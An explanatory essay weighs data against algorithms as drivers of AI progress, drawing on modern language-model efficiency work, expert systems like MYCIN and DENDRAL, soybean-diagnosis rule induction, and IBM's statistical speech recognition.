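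Byrnes also tried his accounting on nanochat, a small language model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat costs $73, a fall of roughly 600 times in seven years. Byrnes guesses that it divides like this:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (tuning) × 8 (better data) = 600.

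Excluding hardware, the improvement is 100x, or a little over 1.9x a year. Data is the largest single factor, though the split among factors is guesswork. GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards, so the comparison would miss most of the benefit of any method that helps more as compute grows.

Some inventions don't fit this kind of accounting. Amodei treats the use of reinforcement learning to train reasoning as a new thing to scale, separate from the multipliers, and Byrnes lists it among changes that nobody can sensibly express as efficiency. One of Byrnes's commenters argues that a set of problems with checkable answers was useless for training reasoning until somebody invented the method. In that case, the algorithm created the demand for the data. This is a fair answer to Morris, who credits the same breakthrough to verifiers as a new source of data, though the method would also have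 been useless without the problems.

### Making scale usable

Supporters of algorithmic invention have a better argument than the multipliers, and it comes from a study that found a larger gain from data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel warns against concluding that work on models mattered less. He thinks its main contribution was to make larger amounts of compute usable. As models, texts and clusters of chips grow, training becomes unstable, runs out of memory, or becomes too slow to be practical. Much model research has aimed to overcome these limits.

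Patel compares the models of 2019 to a small sailboat and today's to a container ship, which isn't necessarily faster but carries thousands of tons without capsizing. By this analogy, the older models needed carefully chosen data, while today's can use anything that might be helpful. Apple's filtering experiments are consistent with this, since larger models did better with looser filters.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a pair of models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens. The 2019 text collection in Patel's experiment had about 9 billion tokens. The larger model is a mixture of experts that uses only 49 billion parameters for each token, which cuts the computation needed for training roughly thirtyfold.

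With this design, the model's error would suddenly jump during training. The engineers could restart from an earlier checkpoint, but the jumps returned. They traced the jumps to extreme values inside the expert layers, which the routing (the step that decides which experts handle a token) seemed to make worse. Two changes kept training stable. One caps the extreme values, and the other chooses experts using a slightly older copy of the model's parameters, which breaks the feedback between the routing and the extreme values. The engineers admit that they don't fully understand why either change works.

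The routing change slows training by about 20% while it is on, so the engineers switch it on only after a jump. It would look slightly harmful if judged only by compute efficiency. But without it the run might have failed, and no amount of clean text would have helped.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Llama 3's architecture barely differs from Llama 2's and credits the improvement mainly to better and more varied data and to a larger training run. Supporters of the data-centric view can cite this, but the larger run was itself an engineering achievement. It used up to 16,000 chips at once, and Meta's developers combined four ways of splitting the work between them to keep the chips at 38–43% of their theoretical speed. Training runs in 2019 reached about 30% on a single chip, according to figures collected by one of Byrnes's commenters. An outsider who looks only at this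 percentage sees almost no progress since 2019, because the engineering went into keeping it from falling as the clusters grew.

Strictly speaking, splitting work between chips is part of neither the learning algorithm nor the data. Patel is therefore crediting a mixture of algorithms and engineering, and the engineering fits better under compute.

### The memory that attention needs

The working memory that Amodei praised in DeepSeek-V3 shows how much an efficiency figure can leave out. A transformer relates words to each other through attention, and each layer has many attention heads working in parallel. For every token, a head computes a query, a key and a value, which are all lists of numbers. The head compares the newest token's query with the keys of all the earlier tokens and draws on the values of the closest matches. The model stores the old keys and values in its working memory,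 called the key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token.

The size of the cache follows from the shape of the model:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number.

The 2 is there because the model stores both a key and a value. In a model with 80 layers and 64 heads of size 128, where every head keeps its own keys and values and each number is stored in two bytes, one token takes 2 × 80 × 64 × 128 × 2 bytes, or about 2.6 MB. A text of 128,000 tokens, about as long as a long novel, takes about 335 GB. The chips that Meta used for Llama 3 have 80 GB of memory each, so the cache for a single user's text would fill more than four of them. The model itself, with 70 billion parameters, takes only 140 GB.

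Grouped-query attention shrinks the cache by making several heads share one set of keys and values. With groups of eight heads, the 64 sets become eight and the cache takes up about 42 GB, which fits on one chip. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has these dimensions. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the same 80 layers and 64 heads for the largest version of Meta's first LLaMA, which did not share keys and values between heads.

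In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) measured how much sharing keys and values reduces quality. They took a trained model with separate keys and values for each attention head, averaged these within each group of heads, and trained the model for another 5% of the original steps. They then compared three versions on summarisation, translation and question answering.

| Keys and values | Average score | Seconds per sample |
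|---|---|---|
| Separate for every head | 47.2 | 1.51 |
| Shared within eight groups | 47.1 | 0.28 |
| One set for all heads | 46.6 | 0.24 |

The grouped version was more than five times as fast and scored a tenth of a point lower. Most of the speedup comes from moving less data. A model has to load the whole cache from memory for every new token it generates, and the chip is idle much of the time while the data loads.

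Grouped-query attention does not improve compute efficiency. Every head still compares its query with every key, so sharing saves little arithmetic in training, and the score is no higher. Counting the extra 5% of training, the gain is a factor slightly below 1. Patel says that grouped-query attention doesn't show up in his results. He estimated compute from parameters and tokens alone, and all his models read at most 2,048 tokens at a time. At that length, the cache in the example is only about 5 GB even without sharing, so there is little need to shrink it.

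These inventions let developers train on whole books and large programs, and run reinforcement learning with long attempts, which a model has to write out one token at a time. Later designs go much further. *DeepSeek-V4* reports a cache that takes about 2% of the space that a common eight-group design would need for a million tokens. A later model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), also shares the cache between layers and stores its main part in four-bit numbers. Byrnes puts these inventions in a group of their own and calls them very important, but says he doesn't know how to quantify them.

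All this makes a good case that algorithms were a bottleneck, since long texts existed long before models could read them.

### *The Bitter Lesson*

Amodei is an awkward person to cite for the importance of new algorithms. Interviewed in Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he says he still holds a hypothesis from 2017, which he called the "Big Blob of Compute", that clever techniques matter little and seven other things matter a lot. They are the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at any scale, and two conditions that keep the calculations numerically stable. The multipliers are consistent with this hypothesis if they only speed up progress in a direction set by the seven factors. Still, two of the seven are about data, and Amodei recalls that OpenAI's early language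 models began to generalise only when they trained on a broad sample of the web.

He describes his hypothesis as basically the same as that of Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use computation have outperformed methods that build in human knowledge, "and by a large margin".

Sutton's explanation is that a research project lasts only a few years. Over that period the available computation seems roughly fixed, so the obvious way to improve a system is to build in expert knowledge. But computation keeps getting cheaper. Suppose that expert knowledge makes a chess program as strong as a plain one with ten times the computation. If the price of computation halves every two years, the plain program catches up in less than seven. Meanwhile, the added knowledge has made the first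 program more complicated and harder to scale. Sutton accepts that researchers could in principle both add knowledge and find ways to use more computation, but says that in practice the two compete for researchers' time.

Sutton describes the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each, researchers built their understanding of the problem into their programs, got an early improvement, reached a plateau, and were outperformed by a simpler method that used more computation. He names two kinds of method that seem to scale without limit. They are learning and search, in which a program works through possible moves and their consequences.

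Sutton's chess example is Deep Blue, which Wissner-Gross had listed as a case of an old algorithm that had lacked the data it needed. Sutton attributes its success to "massive, deep search" on special hardware, an explanation that is closer to the truth.

Sutton's essay has no measurements and doesn't clearly separate general methods from built-in knowledge. He praises modern vision systems for using only convolution and a few similar assumptions. But convolution itself builds in the knowledge that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in an image, so some built-in knowledge evidently scales well.

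Sutton's lesson can be stated more exactly in terms of compute-efficiency gains. The gain from hand-built knowledge shrinks as compute grows, while the gain from Sutton's general methods, which are scale-dependent improvements, rises. In this version invention still matters, because somebody has to find the methods that scale, but Sutton rejects the kind of invention that looks best on current computers.

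### Two readings of one essay

Writers who favour data read the essay as support for their view. John D. Cook (2025), in *Rich Sutton’s bitter lesson of AI*, restates it as enormous data and statistics beating rules. The text partly supports this reading, since Sutton attributes the success of deep learning in speech recognition partly to "huge training sets". He also warns researchers against designing systems around their own theories of how thinking works, which sounds much like the complaint about "new-model-itis".

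A system that learns by imitation can't turn computation into ability without something to imitate. Meta's developers found that the best number of training tokens grows roughly as C^0.53, where C is compute. A hundred times more compute then calls for about 11 times more text, with the rest going into a larger model. For language models, following Sutton's advice has therefore meant collecting vast amounts of data.

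But Sutton values learning, like search, as a way to use computation, and some of his examples are systems that need little or no human data. A chess program gets stronger by searching deeper, without any new game data. A Go program that plays against itself produces its own training data, and more computation gives it more games, so data can't be the scarce input.

The end of the essay is even harder to reconcile with the data-centric reading. Sutton wants systems that can make discoveries, "not which contain what we have discovered". A collection of human writing is a record of what people have discovered, and a company that pays doctors to write example answers is adding to that record by hand. In 2025, Sutton called it an interesting question whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson. They use massive computation, he said, but they are "also a way of putting in lots of human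 knowledge" (quoted in lecture slides by Anna Rogers, a language model researcher, 2026). He has since argued for learning from experience instead.

Defenders of the data-centric reading can reply that nobody wrote this knowledge into the program. A general method extracted it from text, and the same method works on medicine, law and computer code without a specialist redesigning it, which is much of what Sutton asked for. This reply is strong as long as there is more text to collect. But Sutton's test is whether a method keeps improving as computation grows, and computation can keep growing after the supply of human examples stops.

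## Experts' rules and experts' examples in expert systems

Expert systems are the clearest case of the built-in human knowledge that Sutton warns against, and Millidge likens them to today's paid experts. Most expert systems did not learn, so researchers debated an older version of the question about data and algorithms, which was whether a program's ability came from its knowledge or from the procedure that reasoned with it. Once programs began to learn rules from experts' decisions, researchers could also ask whether experts pass on more by stating rules or by supplying examples.

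### One rule in MYCIN

MYCIN, which grew out of Edward Shortliffe's doctoral thesis at Stanford in the 1970s, diagnosed blood infections and meningitis and recommended drugs. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, reproduces one of its rules, Rule 85. In plain English it reads:

IF the culture comes from the blood, and the organism is gram-negative (it does not hold a standard laboratory stain), and the organism is rod-shaped, and the patient is a compromised host (someone with weakened defences),

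THEN there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that the organism is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

MYCIN works backwards from the question it has to answer. To identify an organism, it collects the rules whose THEN part names one, including Rule 85, and checks their conditions. Laboratory results give the organism's stain and shape. If nobody has entered whether the patient is a compromised host, MYCIN looks for other rules that could determine this or asks the physician. Rule 85 applies only if all four of its conditions hold, and MYCIN then records the organism the rule names with a certainty of 0.6.

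Other rules may point to the same bacterium. Rule 37 adds a certainty of 0.1 if a gram-negative rod can live with or without oxygen and the patient did not catch the infection in hospital. MYCIN lets each new piece of support close part of the gap that the earlier support left open:

0.6 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.64.

In a preliminary evaluation of MYCIN, a majority of the expert panel rated its decisions as the same as their own or equally good in 90% of the cases.

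### Knowledge over inference

Edward Feigenbaum, who worked on expert systems at Stanford, summed up their lesson as "in the knowledge is the power". He argued that a program's problem-solving ability comes mainly from specialist knowledge, and only "very secondarily" from how general or powerful its inference method is. Human expertise seems to work the same way. A chess master is unlikely to be an expert algebraist, which suggests that expertise does not come mainly from general reasoning.

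His best example is PUFF, a program for diagnosing lung disease. Its engineers took MYCIN, removed the rules about infections and added 55 rules about lungs, which they worked out with a specialist from 100 selected cases. On 150 other cases, PUFF agreed with the specialist about 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how closely the two had to match. The specialist spent less than 50 hours on the project. So the same simple procedure worked in two branches of medicine, and only the knowledge had to change. PUFF's engineers didn't try a better procedure, so we don't know whether one would have added much.

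DENDRAL, which Feigenbaum and his colleagues began in 1965, offers a more detailed test. It works out a molecule's structure from the output of a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules up and measures the fragments. Rules about which bonds tend to break suggest likely pieces of the molecule. A generator then lists the structures that contain those pieces, and a final stage predicts each candidate's spectrum and ranks the candidates by how well the predicted spectra match the measured one.

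For one compound with 20 carbon atoms, knowledge of mass spectrometry alone would have left more than 1.25 million candidate structures. The team added readings from a second instrument, based on nuclear magnetic resonance, and a simple theory for interpreting them. Only the correct structure remained. This large gain came partly from a new measurement of the molecule, so it can't all be attributed to knowledge. A comparison within DENDRAL better isolates the effect of knowledge. The program used the same procedure to interpret instrument data for all families of molecules, but it rivalled human experts only on the few families for which chemists had given it specialist knowledge.

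DENDRAL also had a good algorithm. Its generator could provably list every legal structure without repeating any, which no human could do as well. Chemists added most of the new knowledge themselves, but extending the program to ring-shaped molecules required a new generator.

Feigenbaum's claim is therefore convincing for narrow problems on the computers of the time. Early versions of DENDRAL had to fit into 64K of working memory, which left little room for brute-force search. Sutton would expect knowledge to outperform search under those conditions, since his argument is about what happens as computation gets cheaper.

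### The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

If a program's power comes from its knowledge, it can improve only as fast as people can add knowledge to it. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter in Bruce Buchanan and Shortliffe's 1984 book on MYCIN, describes this as a bottleneck that was obvious from the early work on DENDRAL. For MYCIN, an expert would suggest a rule, and an engineer would enter it and rerun old cases to see whether anything had broken. The two would discuss any problems, and then the expert would try new cases until the program failed again and the process started over.

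Experts were usually willing to help, but according to Feigenbaum, an expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing", so asking for the rules directly didn't get very far. Showing the expert many specific cases and discussing what the program had got wrong worked better. So even systems that contained only rules already depended a good deal on examples.

The developers had also hoped that experts could write each rule without studying the others or learning how the program would use it. *Knowledge Engineering* admits that both hopes were too optimistic. Some experts needed to see similar rules before they could assign a certainty to a new one, and some needed to understand how a rule would affect the final answer. In the early years, the developers spent much of their time changing the code to handle new kinds of knowledge, and sometimes to make it work at all. This counts against neatly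 dividing an expert system into powerful knowledge and an unimportant procedure.

One way round the bottleneck was to learn the rules from examples. Meta-DENDRAL took the spectra of molecules with known structures and searched for rules about how they break. It started with the most general rule possible, in effect "anything breaks off anything", and made it more specific for as long as the evidence supported it. Feigenbaum reports that these rules rivalled those of his collaborating chemists. For some complex ringed molecules, the program found good rules that chemists had not fully worked out. Because it learned from physical measurements, gaps in the chemists' understanding did not limit what it could learn, although people still chose the form of the rules.

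### Soybean diseases in Illinois

The best-known comparison of experts' stated rules with rules learned from examples concerns the diagnosis of soybean diseases. In *Knowledge acquisition by encoding expert rules versus computer induction from examples* (1999, a reprint of a 1980 paper), Michalski and Chilausky compared learning rules from cases with the usual method of encoding experts' knowledge directly, which they considered slow and laborious. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) describes the resulting system and its scores. The system used a few dozen features that a grower could check without a microscope, such as the month, the rainfall and the condition of the leaves.

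For one set of rules, the researchers formalised plant pathologists' accounts of how they make a diagnosis. The rule for powdery mildew has three significant signs: the month is August or September, the leaves are abnormal, and mildew is growing on their upper surface. Two further signs, low rainfall and a temperature that is at least normal, merely support the diagnosis. The system scores the rule as

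0.8 × (average for the significant signs) + 0.2 × (average for the supporting signs).

A plant with all three significant signs of powdery mildew and one supporting sign scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The same plant scores 0.79 on the rule for downy mildew, which checks for growth on the underside of the leaf. The system lists every disease that passes a threshold and scores within 0.2 of the top score, so it suggests powdery mildew first and downy mildew as an alternative.

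For the other set, a program called AQ11 learned from 290 of the pathologists' diagnoses. Programs of this family look for combinations of features that cover every example of a disease and no example of any other. The induced rule for purple seed stain gives that diagnosis if either of these descriptions fits:

- The density and height of the plants are normal, rainfall is normal or higher, the damage is minor, any leaf spots lack yellow halos, and the seeds are abnormal and discoloured but of normal size.
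- The leaves are normal, and the seeds are abnormal but of normal size.

The second description doesn't mention the discoloured seeds that give the disease its name. It presumably works because no other disease in the examples damages the seeds in this way without affecting the leaves. A pathologist probably wouldn't describe the disease like that, and the rule could easily misclassify a disease missing from the examples.

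The researchers tested both sets of rules on 340 cases.

| | Rules from pathologists' accounts | Rules induced from diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| First suggestion correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease among the suggestions | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Suggestions per case | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The first suggestion was wrong in about 96 cases with the pathologists' rules and in about eight with the induced ones.

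### Why the induced rules won

Pathologists supplied both the accounts and the diagnoses, so the induced rules did not benefit from better experts. This is the comparison's main strength, because it comes close to testing the same knowledge in two forms. But the diagnoses were useless without AQ11 to generalise from them, so part of the gain can fairly be credited to the algorithm. Ben-David and Mandel (1995) point out in *Classification Accuracy* that AQ11 also used background knowledge taken from experts, so the experiment compared examples plus some stated knowledge with stated knowledge alone.

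The table suggests another explanation. The pathologists' rules put the right disease somewhere on the list in 96.9% of cases, so most of their mistakes were in ranking. Ranking depends on the weights, and the researchers had assumed the values of 0.8 and 0.2. The pathologists may have known which signs mattered most for each disease but had no way to express it in the formula. Fitting the weights to the 290 diagnoses would have been a useful third comparison and might have closed much of the gap.

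The researchers did tune other parts of the scoring separately for each set of rules. By trial and error, they chose a threshold of 0.65 for the pathologists' rules and 0.80 for the induced ones, and different formulas for combining alternative descriptions of a disease. This gave each set a fair chance, but it means the percentages measure the rules and the scoring together. They used the same batch program to choose scoring methods and to produce the results. If they tuned on the 340 test cases, the percentages in both columns are somewhat too high.

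About ten years later, Marion Edwards, a teaching fellow at the University of Buckingham, tried to check the figures for the pathologists' rules on a public copy of the data. As Bloedorn and Edwards (1992) report in *Soybean data explanation*, she could not reproduce them, even for simple rules. The public copy has the right number of cases of each disease but is evidently not the original. It lists 144 plants whose stems were both normal and lodged (bent over), probably because somebody swapped the codes for yes and no. Michalski's group sent her another file, but it had only 17 cases of each disease and 50 features instead of 35.

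Correcting the contradictions made little difference. In one of Edwards's own analyses, which used adapted rules and a different scoring method, the right disease was among those identified in 82.9% of cases before the corrections and 83.0% after, averaged across diseases. The contradictory codes therefore don't explain why she couldn't match the published results.

Edwards also found that the two data files disagree about rainfall for a disease called phyllosticta leaf spot. The pathologists' rule required normal or high rainfall, which fits the file from Michalski's group, while the induced rule required normal or low rainfall, which fits the public data. She could not tell which was right. If somebody had entered the rainfall wrongly before the experiment, AQ11 would have learned the error and scored well for repeating it on the test cases, while the pathologists' correct rule would have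 scored worse. The public test data include only ten cases of this disease, too few to account for a gap of 26 percentage points, but the discrepancy shows how this kind of test can favour rules derived from the same records as the test cases.

The induced rules probably were better at matching the recorded diagnoses. The size of their lead is much less certain.

### Students, lecturers and cancer patients

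Ben-David and Mandel tried the comparison again without giving the learner any expert knowledge. They gave business students four facts about each of 100 imaginary lecturers and asked them to grade the lecturers on a five-point scale, then write down the rules they had used. Most students finished grading in under 20 minutes, but most spent over an hour on the rules. Only 14 of the 39 students who did the grading finished their rules to their own satisfaction.

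The researchers then trained three kinds of model on 70% of each student's grades and tried to predict the rest. The average squared error was 0.32 for neural networks, 0.53 for ordinary regression and 0.55 for a method that compares each lecturer with stored examples. The rules students gave to describe their own judgement had an error of 1.27. Giving every lecturer the average grade would have done better, with an error of about 0.98, a rough estimate based on the grades' standard deviation of 0.99.

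This result supports the data-centric view more strongly than the soybean experiment does, because even the worst of the three learning methods had less than half the error of the stated rules. The choice of method mattered less than the switch to examples. But the students weren't experts, and they couldn't test and revise their rules as the developers of MYCIN did for years. Ben-David and Mandel give both as reasons for caution.

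Both of these experiments also measured agreement with people's judgements. *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15 and Its Testing Application* (Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues, 1986) used medical records from Ljubljana in which the true outcome was sometimes known. AQ15, a descendant of AQ11, predicted whether breast cancer would return with up to 68% accuracy, compared with 64% for five specialists. It located patients' original tumours with 41% accuracy, compared with 42% for four oncologists. The researchers note that the recorded features were not enough to separate the outcomes in either task, so those records limited how much a better algorithm could have improved accuracy.

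These results favour examples over stated rules, but the evidence is weaker than that for knowledge over inference. The soybean figures are hard to check, the students were amateurs working on a toy problem, and the cancer study compared learned rules with doctors, not with rules that doctors had written.

### Decision trees and autopilots

Commercial software soon began to use learning from examples. ID3, a method developed by the computer scientist Ross Quinlan, builds a decision tree, a series of questions leading to a classification. According to *Machine Learning*, an introductory account, variants of ID3 have learned to classify chess endgames and soybean diseases, and early commercial tools for acquiring knowledge, such as VP-Expert and 1st-Class, drew on this approach.

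At each step, ID3 picks the question that does most to reduce entropy, the measure of unpredictability:

gain = H(all examples) − Σ (share of examples in group) × H(group).

If four of eight plants have powdery mildew and four have downy mildew, the entropy is 1 bit. Asking which side of the leaf the mildew is on separates the diseases completely, for a gain of 1 bit. If asking about the month leaves two groups of four, each split three to one, each group has an entropy of about 0.81 bits, so the gain is only 0.19. ID3 therefore asks about the leaf first, and would repeat the process inside any group that was still mixed. The user no longer has to state the rule, but still has to think of asking about the leaf.

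Flying an aircraft is harder to put into words than diagnosing a plant. In *Learning to Fly* (1992), Claude Sammut, Donald Michie and two colleagues modified a flight simulator to record how three people used the controls, along with the aircraft's position, speed and attitude. Each person flew the same route 30 times, from take-off to landing, which produced about 90,000 events. The researchers divided the route into seven stages and matched each action to the aircraft's state slightly earlier, to allow for the pilot's reaction time. They then used C4.5, Quinlan's successor to ID3, to learn a separate decision tree for each control in each stage.

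The trees worked as an autopilot that could take off, follow the route and land. This early success for behavioural cloning transferred a skill that nobody had written down as rules.

However, the autopilot coped badly with noise and variations in the flight, partly because small errors could carry it into situations that the logs didn't cover. The trees were also too complicated for people to understand. Pilots flew in such different styles that the researchers trained on each pilot's logs separately, so logs from more pilots would not necessarily have helped. The researchers also had to supply the seven stages themselves, which was a substantial piece of built-in knowledge. The experiment did not compare the autopilot with one built from rules stated by the pilots. Engineers had been building autopilots from the equations of flight for decades, so demonstrations were not the only way to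 automate flying.

### Cyc

Nothing in MYCIN's rules prevented it from recommending antibiotics for a dead patient. Its developers assumed that the doctors using it would supply the common sense. In 1984 Douglas Lenat, another veteran of Feigenbaum's group, started Cyc, a project to codify common sense. It employed people to enter everyday facts and rules in a formal language. Lenat hoped that a program with enough of them could eventually learn the rest by reading.

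Lenat estimated early on that Cyc would need about 250,000 rules. By 2017 it had about 24.5 million rules and assertions, which had taken well over 1,000 person-years of work. It had some commercial and government users, but it had not become the general-purpose learner that Lenat wanted. Language models have since acquired a much broader, though less reliable, knowledge of everyday matters from text that people wrote for other reasons.

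Cyc is weak evidence against the knowledge principle, since a single project can fail for many reasons and outsiders have had few chances to compare it with other systems. It is stronger evidence against entering knowledge by hand, because more computing power could speed up Cyc's reasoning, but its supply of knowledge still depended largely on how fast its staff could write.

Cyc also showed that inference methods matter more as a system's knowledge grows, which limits how widely Feigenbaum's low opinion of them applies. A simple procedure is enough to search PUFF's 55 rules. A general-purpose reasoner is far too slow with millions of assertions, so Cyc's developers ended up writing more than a thousand specialised reasoning modules.

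## Large corpora and new models in speech recognition

Speech researchers also had to choose between writing down what experts knew and learning from examples. Unlike the builders of expert systems, they then measured error rates on shared recordings for decades. In a few cases they changed only the model or only the recordings, which makes it easier to separate the effect of data from that of algorithms.

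### ARPA and IBM

In 1971 ARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began a six-year programme on understanding speech. A study group led by the AI researcher Allen Newell recommended that recognisers use many more kinds of knowledge, from acoustics and vocabulary up to sentence structure and meaning. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, co-written by Raj Reddy and James Baker, who both took part in the programme, describes two ways of doing this. Hearsay, from Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University, used semi-independent modules that each handled one kind of knowledge and cooperated on the answer. Dragon, which James and Janet Baker built at the same university, put all the knowledge into one statistical model and searched for the best overall match.

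Frederick Jelinek, in his 2009 speech *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, calls Dragon clearly the best of the programme's recognisers. But the system that met ARPA's targets was Harpy, also from Carnegie Mellon. Jelinek counts Harpy among the systems that relied on templates and hand-written rules, while Baker and Reddy's history groups it with Dragon because it also searched for one best overall match. The programme was therefore a less clear win for statistics than Sutton's account suggests.

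In 1972, a separate speech group led by Jelinek started work at IBM. IBM's motive was partly commercial. The company worried that computers would soon be powerful enough for everything its customers needed, and speech recognition looked likely to need much more computation.

### The most probable words

Jelinek's group treated speech as a message that had passed through a noisy channel. Given a sound A, the recogniser should choose the words W for which P(W | A) is highest. By Bayes' rule, this is the same as choosing the W that maximises

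P(A | W) × P(W),

because the only other term, the probability of the sound, is the same for every candidate. P(A | W) is the acoustic model, which estimates how likely those words are to produce that sound. P(W) is the language model, which estimates how likely anyone is to say those words in the first place.

Suppose a mumbled phrase sounds slightly more like "send it to the bang" than "send it to the bank", with acoustic probabilities of 0.03 and 0.02. If the language model gives the phrases probabilities of one in a million and one in ten thousand, the recogniser multiplies the two probabilities for each phrase, gets 3 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, and picks "bank".

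IBM's acoustic model was a hidden Markov model, like Dragon's. It represents a word as a chain of states that correspond roughly to the word's successive sounds. The word "table" has states for T, EI, B and L. Every hundredth of a second, the model produces a sound with probabilities that depend on its current state, then either stays in that state or moves to the next. The same model can fit a slow speaker by staying longer in each state. The states are "hidden" because the recogniser receives only the sounds and has to infer which state produced each one.

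The training method for these models alternates between estimating which moments of a recording belong to which state and updating the probabilities to fit. Nobody has to mark where each sound begins and ends, so the algorithm made it possible to train on recordings with ordinary transcripts, which are much cheaper to produce.

### Why a language model needs so much text

IBM's group at first avoided estimating P(W) by recognising sentences from an artificial grammar, such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol." The grammar supplied the exact probabilities. Around 1978 the group moved to real office correspondence with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, and had to estimate the probabilities from text. It settled on trigrams, which predict each word from the two before it.

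In an invented example, a training text of 100,000 words contains "send the" ten times. The next word is "report" six times, "invoice" four times and "parcel" never. The simple estimate for "parcel" is 0/10, so the recogniser could never output "send the parcel", however clearly somebody said it. IBM's solution was smoothing, which mixes in estimates from shorter sequences. If "the" occurs 1,000 times, "the parcel" five times and "parcel" 20 times, then with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1,

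P(parcel | send the) = 0.6 × 0/10 + 0.3 × 5/1,000 + 0.1 × 20/100,000 ≈ 0.0015.

The recogniser can now output "send the parcel", but the estimate is crude. "Eat the parcel" would get the same probability if it was also missing from the text. A trigram model needs far more text to learn that people send parcels and don't eat them. A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 125 billion trigrams, so even a billion-word text would contain less than 1% of them. Most of the missing trigrams are nonsense, but people do say many of them.

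### How data-centric was IBM?

Jelinek describes his group's approach as "data-centric", and a research project at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science sums up the group's mandate as "There's no data like more data." But Jelinek's speech also lists many algorithms that IBM introduced and the rest of the field adopted.

Sounds change depending on their neighbours. The T in "table", for example, differs from the T in "stop", so IBM modelled each sound together with the sounds on either side. With about 50 basic sounds, this required 50³, or 125,000, separate models, far more than the group could estimate from its recordings, so it used decision trees to merge contexts that needed similar treatment. Like smoothing, this made limited data go further, which is evidence both that data was scarce and that algorithms mattered.

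Some of these inventions became less useful as text became plentiful. Jelinek says that decision trees also improved IBM's language model but didn't seem worth the extra complexity, particularly once the internet supplied enormous amounts of text.

Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx (1987) could recognise continuous speech from speakers it had not been trained on. In their history, Baker and Reddy say the key was training on more speech from many different speakers. Dragon NaturallySpeaking, Baker's dictation program, took 15 years to develop. They attribute its success to simplified algorithms that could run in real time on a desktop computer, rather than to radically new algorithms with lower error rates.

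### Parsed sentences and parliamentary debates

Jelinek's group at IBM was sure that a language model based on grammar would outperform trigrams. In 1987 it commissioned the University of Lancaster to build a treebank, a collection of sentences with their grammatical structure marked. IBM would accept somewhat lower quality to get more data, so it asked for intelligent native speakers instead of linguists to mark the sentences, and expected their mistakes to cancel out. The treebank led to new software for parsing sentences, but Jelinek reports no gain in speech recognition from it. Decades later, according to Baker and Reddy's history, most recognisers still predicted each word from the few before it.

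The group had more success with translation, which it also took up in 1987. It used the same formula, choosing for each French sentence F the English sentence E that maximises P(F | E) × P(E). This time it didn't have to commission any data, because the Canadian parliament published its proceedings in English and French. A reviewer rejected the group's first results in 1988, writing that "The crude force of computers is not science", but the work started the field of statistical machine translation.

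This resembles Wissner-Gross's pattern, in which an existing algorithm succeeds once someone finds the right dataset. But Canada had been printing its parliamentary debates in both languages for about a century, so the data also existed before the method and the computers needed to use it.

Also in 1987, Jelinek went to DARPA, as ARPA was by then called, to argue that the United States needed a large shared collection of language data. IBM could not host it because owners of text would charge such a rich company too much. The resulting Linguistic Data Consortium was based at the University of Pennsylvania. Collections like this let researchers everywhere train and test on the same material, including the newspaper readings in Wissner-Gross's 1994 example. He dates the hidden Markov model to ten years earlier, but Dragon had used one by 1975.

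### A thousand times more text

Shared datasets also encouraged researchers to keep comparing algorithms on the same small amount of text. Banko and Brill, two Microsoft researchers who wanted to improve a grammar checker, tried adding text instead. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), they had programs fill a gap in a sentence by choosing between easily confused words, such as "to", "two" and "too". A speech recogniser's language model has to make the same choice when words sound alike. Any well-edited text already contains the right answers, so nobody had to label it by hand.

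Earlier work on this task had used at most a million words. Banko and Brill collected a billion and trained four learning methods on increasing amounts of it. Accuracy kept rising by a roughly constant amount for each tenfold increase in text, and none of the methods was close to its limit at a million words.

The ranking of the methods also changed as the training data grew. In a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, Banko and Brill report that the simplest method, which looked only at the word on each side of the gap, was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion. Trained on ten million words, it beat every other method trained on one million.

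These results support the data-centric view as practical advice, since a researcher with a million words had more to gain from extra text than from a better algorithm. But the change in ranking shows that the choice of algorithm still mattered with a thousand times more text, and that tests on small datasets had not identified the best one. One method in the companion paper couldn't benefit from more than 100 million words because it couldn't run on a larger corpus.

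Banko and Brill also looked at the mistakes that remained after training on a billion words. For one of the better methods, 57% of them involved an informative word that wasn't in the training text, which more text might fix. Another 42% occurred because the program's features were not enough to decide, so more text would not help.

Correct labels mattered too. Banko and Brill had ten programs trained on a million words label more text, and kept only the labels on which all ten agreed. For "then" and "than", accuracy rose from 96.2% to 97.2% with 100 million words of text, then fell to 95.9% with 500 million. Accuracy was 98.8% with correct labels for the full billion words.

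### *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*

In 2009, the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira turned this kind of result into a general argument. They wrote in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* that "simple models and a lot of data trump more elaborate models" that have less data. One of their examples is a program that fills in the background after someone removes an object from a photograph. The same algorithm worked badly with thousands of photographs to copy from and well with millions.

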